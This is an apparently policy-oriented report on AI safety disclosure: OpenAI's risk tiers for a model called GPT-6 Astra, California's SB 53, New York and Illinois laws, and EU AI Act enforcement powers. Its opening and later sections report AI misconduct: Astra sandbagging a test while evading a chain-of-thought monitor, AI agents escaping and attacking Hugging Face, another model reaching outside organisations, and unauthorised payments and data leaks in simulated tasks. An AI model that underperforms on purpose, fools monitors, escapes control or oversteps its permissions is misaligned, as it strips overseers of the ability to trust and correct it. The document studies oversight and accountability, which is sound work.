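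Readers lack an important answer about loss of control. OpenAI writes, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. A model belongs in tier 2 if it is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Some results in the Astra card point toward tier 2. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor designed for a set of hidden sabotage tasks caught almost every attempt. That monitor could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. An outsider can't tell from these results which tier OpenAI would choose.

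OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of its framework. It promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", which doesn't quite commit it to printing a tier number in every card. The company may also have assigned the tiers in a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report, in which case it would have made the assessments but failed to publish them. However, the framework equates this report with the transparency report required by SB 53, so a regulator would know which document to request.

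A similar argument over wording had occurred in February. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for cyber capability, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's answer that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not. Gallagher objects that OpenAI had acknowledged it had no robust way to test for that ability, and cites two outside commentators who did not find the wording ambiguous. Since these disputes depend on the meaning of single phrases, researchers might do better to ask what a phrase means when a company publishes its framework, before it has a model to release under it.

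California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. The facts overlap with the Midas Project's concern, because the attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. As of early December, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the missing tiers.

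### Making developers disclose their choices

The Midas Project could compare a promise with a result because OpenAI had written the promise down. Many decisions that shape a safety claim never appear as promises, and readers may not notice that anyone made them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, November 2026) proposed a way to expose these decisions. Developers already report methods and findings under the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary document that most directly sets out how to comply with the AI Act. But they also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing, and the Code largely lets them choose which of these judgements to explain.

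One of her examples comes from the biology tests in the Astra card, where Astra refused many of the questions. A refusal might mean that the model could not answer, or that it could but declined. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63 to 90 percent, above the 80 percent threshold that OpenAI uses as a sign of dangerous ability. Astra passed this threshold on three of the four tests at this level with the adjustment, but only two without it. Counting refusals as correct is cautious, since it risks overstating the danger instead of missing it. But it rests on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and OpenAI presents that judgment in the card as part of the method.

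Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. She argues that better science would not settle this case, because people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much monitoring a company may give up. Her third example concerns corporate discretion. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but she objects that the public has to depend on that good faith.

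Under the proposal, the AI Office would publish and maintain a taxonomy of the steps that require such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would match each decision to a step and give the principle behind it, but they would remain free to decide as they liked. The Office could then compare companies, see which of them regularly make unusual choices, and challenge those choices. Martino Lena wants this in the next revision of the Code, and thinks the Office could draft a first version from public documents without waiting for the companies.

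The decision about when to stop testing is an example of what this could add. OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without their help. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a build without some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. A team that had allowed one day for the test would have recorded no successful attack, and its system card might have presented this as a fact about the model. Under the taxonomy, the developer would have to state the time limit, who set it, and why they thought it was long enough.

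A disclosure rule like this could easily produce empty answers. A developer could write "we tested until we were satisfied" beside every step, much as Anthropic repeated a single sentence in its answers to the transparency index. Because the proposal sets no standard for a good justification, the Office might be able to show that an answer was thin but not that it was wrong. A fixed list will also miss kinds of decisions nobody has thought of yet, so the Office would have to keep revising it.

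The refusal example also only partly supports the case for a taxonomy, because OpenAI published the scores with and without the adjustment, so Martino Lena could identify the choice and criticise it under the existing rules. A taxonomy would be more useful for choices that companies don't explain at all, and for readers who lack the time to search a long card for them. It would probably work best if companies also gave a number for each entry, such as the score under the alternative method or the hours spent before stopping.

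### Who can ask, and who has to answer

A good question gets an answer only if the company has some reason to give one, and the reason depends on who is asking.

A regulator might send OpenAI these questions about Astra:

- Which loss-of-control tier did you assign to GPT-6 Astra, on what date, and who approved it?
- Please provide the Safety and Security Model Report and the written justification for accepting the model's risks, by January 15.
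- If you did not assign a tier, who decided that this was not "appropriate and practicable", and where did they record the decision?

Regulators have the best standing to demand an answer. Since August 2, 2026, as Martino Lena explains, the European Commission has been able to act through the AI Office to demand documents from developers, and it can also evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. In California, the November suit shows that the attorney general is willing to go to court. Regulators have difficulty knowing what to ask for, but they can use a comparison like the Midas Project's to identify the document and the sentence that the company may have violated.

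A researcher would ask more about the measurements:

- How many different tasks were in the test with the planted services, and how many times did you run each one?
- Which version did you test, and what changed before release?
- How often did people check the automatic grader, and how often did they overrule it?

A researcher usually has no legal right to a reply. One who tests a model under an agreement with the developer can make access to this information a term of the agreement, but the developer may then want a say in what the researcher publishes. Others depend on publicity. The public learned of OpenAI's response to the Midas Project, for instance, from the company's answers to Fortune's reporters. Researchers can also pass their findings to a regulator, and some EU bodies have formal channels for complaints. Researchers who test a model without permission face legal risks.

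Business customers should ask about the product in the form they intend to use it:

- With our settings and our software connected, how often did the model make a payment or send data without permission?
- Did you measure that with the standard confirmation policy, and what happens if we change it?
- Will you tell us before you replace the version we tested?

The Astra card shows why the settings matter. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, a policy telling the model when to ask for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. It did not reduce data leaks, which were 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks hard, so the rates in a normal office should be lower. A customer can ask for figures from its own kind of work. Including the answer in the contract may allow the customer to claim damages if it is false.

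Individual users can ask simpler questions, such as whether a published result applies to the version on their account, or what the company does when someone reports that the model gave dangerous advice. They have little bargaining power because they accept the company's standard terms. They can complain to a consumer regulator, which may act if many people report the same problem. Someone harmed by the product may also be able to sue.

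Public interest groups are now trying to get answers in court on behalf of the public. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in California over models that acted outside human control. If the case goes forward, the groups could demand internal documents from the companies. They must first show that they are entitled to sue, because California allows private parties to use this law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct.

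## What must developers publish under American state laws?

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws will apply from January 1, 2027. All three are milder successors to SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them.

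That same month Newsom asked the heads of three research institutions for advice on guardrails, which led to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, and the science of evaluating AI is immature, so a legislature that wrote detailed technical rules might easily get them wrong. The state can instead let companies choose their methods, make them publish what they do, and use the evidence to decide whether it needs stricter rules. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of accidents provide the verification. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill, but they wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish and suggested legal protection for outside evaluators.

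Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to fit this approach, and credited the report in his July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in other states also came to focus more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

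SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting incidents, but it doesn't require any outside evaluation of a model or set a minimum standard for a company's safety practices.

### Whom SB 53 binds

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about which companies have which duties, so it helps to read the law itself, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. For example, a base model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 4 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

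Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Every frontier developer | The public |
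| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Anyone the company addresses |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Summarise risk assessments for each new model | Large developers | The public |
| Summarise risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
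| Make no false or misleading statements about following the framework | Large developers | Anyone the company addresses |

According to Lawfare, the California bill requires companies to publish basic information about a model even before they earn any revenue, while most of the reporting duties begin at $500 million in revenue. This account is closer to the bill's text than the California Legislature's own digest, which says that only large developers must produce the framework, the model reports and the incident reports.

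However, penalties apply only to large developers. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models, publish nothing about it, and face no fine under the act, even though it would be breaking the law.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company is covered, because few developers disclose their training computation and SB 53 doesn't require them to publish it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions, considering, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify them. The Carnegie Endowment warned that computation thresholds can also miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training.

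Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
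- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of more than fifty people counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though Brookings and others mention only deaths. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so if a chatbot harmed thousands of people one at a time by giving them bad medical advice, that harm would probably not qualify.

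### What a framework and a model report contain

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, the precautions it takes when a model may have them, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The act sets no minimum for any of these subjects, so a company could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them.

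In the report that accompanies a new model, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A customer could find most of this on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to carry out the framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this. Companies may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material.

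The ban on false statements extends beyond these documents to anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. On a plain reading, this includes blog posts and interviews. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

### One model release, date by date

Take an invented company that earned $400 million in 2025 and $800 million in 2026. In November 2026 it starts training the model described above, with a planned total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it intends to release the model on April 12, 2027. Its duties in California would run roughly like this:

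- **November 2026:** Starting the training run makes the company a frontier developer. It has nothing to file yet, but it must report any critical safety incident and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.
- **January 1, 2027:** Its revenue for 2026 makes it a large developer. The act gives no grace period, so its framework should be on its website that day.
- **By the end of March:** It sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.
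- **April 12:** It publishes the model report no later than the release itself.
- **June:** It decides that one of the thresholds in its framework is too strict and relaxes it. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- **September:** It releases an upgrade. If this is a "substantially modified" version of the model, the company must publish a new report.
- **By January 2028:** It reviews the framework, as it must at least once a year.

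The company sends very little of this to the state. It publishes the framework and the model report on its own website, and the act doesn't require any official to read them. In Bovens's terms, the company must explain itself, but the act names no forum that has to consider the explanation. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over a bad framework, but someone has to notice the problem first.

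The September upgrade shows how much the company decides for itself. As one of the ten subjects in its framework, the company writes its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A loosely worded test could let a company avoid a new report for a change like Google's Deep Think update.

If the company cancelled the April release, it would not have to publish a report, because the duty applies only when a developer makes a model available for outsiders to use. SB 53 therefore does not require a model report from a developer that shelves a model after bad safety tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It also does not require one for the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some information about such models should reach the Office of Emergency Services through the quarterly summaries, but these are exempt from California's public records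 law.

### How New York and Illinois compare

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. The two laws now have identical requirements for frameworks and model reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

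Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | Close to California's, with the same definition of catastrophic risk | Close to California's, plus outside audits |
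| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; only the attorney general can sue for penalties | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces some duties | Only the attorney general enforces |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

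According to the AI Law Wiki, New York's original bill would have set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the amendments cut by 90 percent, and a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day. Latham & Watkins lists the Illinois penalties. Late changes to the Illinois bill made clear that private citizens can't sue under it. The changes also require large developers to pay fees toward the cost of running the scheme, the Daily Herald reports.

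In April 2027, the hypothetical company could probably use the same model report in all three states. It would also need to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, each identifying the business and where it operates. If it filed the New York statement 90 days late, it would owe $90,000.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers sell the same models nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are at least roughly equivalent.

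New York's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important difference between the two laws. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services decide by regulation which federal standards can replace the state's incident reporting system, but it doesn't let any agency specify what a good framework contains. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to make and enforce rules. If the department required more detail, developers might find it simplest to publish the more detailed version everywhere.

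### When the company writes the rule

SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises, because it holds them to the frameworks they publish. One developer might promise never to release a model that scores above 50 percent on a given test, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" after a worrying result. If both release the same model after it scores above 50 percent, only the first has broken the law.

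Anthropic provides the most direct evidence that this happens. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had long contained detailed commitments to take specific precautions or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much less detailed, with tiers of risk but no binding precautions attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central one, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, but anyone can compare the two documents.

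A developer that moves a promise into a voluntary document may still face some legal liability over it. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the claim was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But he would have to overcome the good-faith defence, and the company could still change the policy at any time.

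Vague wording can also help a developer defend itself when it is accused of breaking a promise. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its promise ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had tried to clear up the ambiguity in the model's safety report. That report came out with the model, so readers got OpenAI's interpretation of the promise when the model was released. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No suit for an SB 53 penalty appears to be public so far.

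Because the penalty is small, developers take less risk by making precise commitments than it might seem, but they also lose little money by breaking them. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue early in 2026. For a company of that size, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fine.

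Precise commitments can give a company that tests its own models a reason to understate their capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a very costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But if he is right that it existed, a law that only demanded exact thresholds might lead companies to report more convenient test results instead of making safer models.

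Defenders of SB 53 reply that prescribing detailed standards would be worse. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, so the law is right not to prescribe any. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the law leaves room for experiments while giving the state information to act on, though its value will depend on how California implements it.

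*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and his co-authors (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), makes the most developed version of this case. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that helps legislators write better laws later. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so he is partly assessing his own idea. Even so, the report says that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

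I think this defence justifies having started with disclosure. It is a weaker argument for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain, because vague frameworks produce little evidence. If a developer reports that its risks are "acceptable" under criteria it hasn't published, a legislator learns almost nothing about what the next law should require.

The defence also depends on verification, and sources disagree about whether SB 53 provides for it. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to do so, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act better supports the objection. The state can sue companies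 and receives confidential summaries that they write themselves, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the test results behind a summary.

SB 53 has still made some difference, because a large developer that broke its own safety policy today would risk a penalty. Before 2026, a company could do so without legal consequence, as xAI did in the case that Drew describes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The Midas Project could now frame its complaints against OpenAI as violations of law instead of broken promises. It is harder to tell whether the law has made any company more careful. California's annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due only from January 1, 2027, and the state has decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a critical safety incident.

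Gallagher replies to Ball that someone other than lawmakers or the companies could write the standards. In the United States, a private expert board writes the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law and policy scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government chooses the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to work out the technical methods.

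Hadfield was one of four experts who advised California on a report released on November 18, 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, summarises the report's main recommendation as having the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing to check that companies meet them. The report also recommends giving the state emergency power to shut down models, reviving part of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but called in August for the law to go further, though one expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors. None of the new recommendations is law yet. Newsom plans an executive order that would let state agencies start preparing for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them, according to *With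 Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

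## What can the European Union make developers hand over?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand the test results behind a developer's summary and run its own tests on the model, powers that SB 53 does not give California. The act, adopted in 2024, regulates many uses of AI. One chapter covers companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the EU, wherever they are based. Its duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission.

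The EU rules also reach more companies than SB 53 does. The basic duties apply regardless of revenue, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold, and can generate language, images or video. Developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This later deadline applies to Claude 4 and o3, two of the models in the 2025 transparency index, but not to the models that have since replaced them.

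### Who gets which documents

Every developer must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Businesses that build on the model, which the act calls "downstream providers", get a shorter set of documents. These must let them understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties. The public gets a summary of the training content.

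| Information | AI Office, on request | Businesses building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage rules, release date and licence | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Type and origin of training data, and how the developer filtered it | Yes | Yes | Partly, in the summary |
| Computation and time used in training | Yes | No duty | No duty |
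| Energy consumption | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Detailed test methods and results, for the largest models | Yes | No duty | No duty |

Few developers publish how much computation they used, but the AI Office can get the figure by asking for it. Customers have no right to it under the act, and neither do journalists who want to know whether a model is above a legal threshold.

Companies keep the technical documentation until an authority requests it, so the Office has to decide which companies to ask. Developers don't have to prepare the documents for authorities and customers if they release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence and publish basic information about its design and use, unless the model is one of the largest. They must still publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

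### What the training summary leaves out

Developers must write the summary on a template that the Commission published in July 2025. Its first part identifies the developer and the model, and covers the kinds of data used, their approximate size, the languages and the date when collection ended. The second part goes through the sources:

- public datasets, with the names of the large ones;
- data licensed from copyright holders, and private datasets from other parties;
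- material that the developer's software collected from websites, including the names of the crawlers, the collection period and the most important domain names;
- data from the company's own users;
- synthetic data, meaning data that other AI models generated.

The last part describes how the developer respected copyright holders who had opted out of AI training, and how it removed illegal content.

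The size field allows coarse answers. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. IBM's 2.5 trillion tokens and AI21 Labs' 1.2 trillion would both go in the middle box, as would datasets a thousand times smaller. A company could complete this field correctly and still not earn the transparency index's point for data size.

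For websites, the developer lists the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of content it took from them (smaller companies can list fewer). If it collected text from two million domains, it would name 200,000. A newspaper would probably be on the list, but a photographer's small website probably wouldn't. The template doesn't require a list of individual works, so even the newspaper could not tell which of its articles the developer had used.

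Developers have to disclose even less about licensed data. They must state whether they have commercial licences with copyright holders and which kinds of content the licences cover, but they don't have to name the copyright holders. The template therefore gives other companies no reason to follow IBM in naming theirs.

The act requires only a "sufficiently detailed" summary, because its drafters wanted to help copyright holders without exposing trade secrets. The template is still a better guide to where a model's knowledge came from than what most developers published before. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had so far provided only cursory information, or none.

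### The largest models and the Code of Practice

The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The base model in the earlier California example was too small for SB 53, but its training compute would be eight times the EU threshold.

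Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

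The act states these duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. It then sends a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model, normally by the day the model goes on sale. The report contains, among other things:

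- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it;
- the results of its risk tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the reasons why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders had any say;
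- any reports from external evaluators, whom the Code requires in many cases.

A careful reader of a system card would want most of this. The random samples are useful because a company can't pick its most flattering examples. The conditions give the Office something to check later. For instance, if a company wrote that its risks were acceptable as long as monitors could read the model's reasoning, the Office could ask what had changed when the next model was harder to monitor.

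The public sees much less, because the Code commits developers to publishing only summarised versions of the framework and the model report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. If OpenAI recorded a loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra in its model report, the AI Office may already have the information the Midas Project was looking for.

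The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have the same duties under the act and must show in some other way that they meet them. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was on the list.

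Developers can also sign and still tell the public very little. Mistral signed but had not published a full safety framework as of July 2026, though it may have sent one to the AI Office.

### From a question to a fine

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to take a developer through roughly these steps, though it can skip some of them:

1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", a round of talks with the company.
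2. The Commission requests information. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can ask for the technical documentation or anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the company, which remains responsible for what they write.
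3. If the documents aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.
4. The Commission can request changes. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, these range from complying with a neglected duty to restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can also ask for measures to reduce the risk.
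5. The Commission can impose a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The third step allows far more access than outside testers now get by agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows access to the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs so the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. It may appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

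The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one that looks right on the evidence so far) that the developer has broken the act.

Fines take longer because the Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages. The company can also see documents from the Commission's file, within limits that protect other companies' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts that period, but the total ordinarily can't exceed ten years.

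For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's size early in 2026, the 3 percent maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed €15 million, because 3 percent of their turnover would be less. A laboratory with almost no revenue, which would face no penalty under SB 53, could in principle be fined €15 million in the EU, though the Commission would have to keep the fine proportionate, so the actual amount might be far lower.

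The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or fails to comply with a request for information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking one of the act's main duties. For example, if the AI Office asks which version of a model the developer tested before release, and the developer names a version it never tested, it could be fined for that answer even if the model is safe.

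Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second one, but Article 101 mentions no second request. The title of the first letters, "Simple request for information", may explain the discrepancy. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it cannot lie in response, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Office may have borrowed that practice, even though Article 91 does not distinguish between the two and requires the company to supply what the Commission requests.

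### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Andreas Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU authorities. He writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then, but that the requests showed the Office expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about the additional duties that apply to them.

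Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Euractiv about the requests that week but did not name the recipients. They included only some developers of the "most advanced" models because the Commission had already been in close contact with several companies. The Commission asked recipients how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these included companies that had not published the training summary and companies that had ignored informal questions.

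On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other questions, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments that the models cannot break out of.

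The Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had acknowledged was true of GPT-6 Astra.

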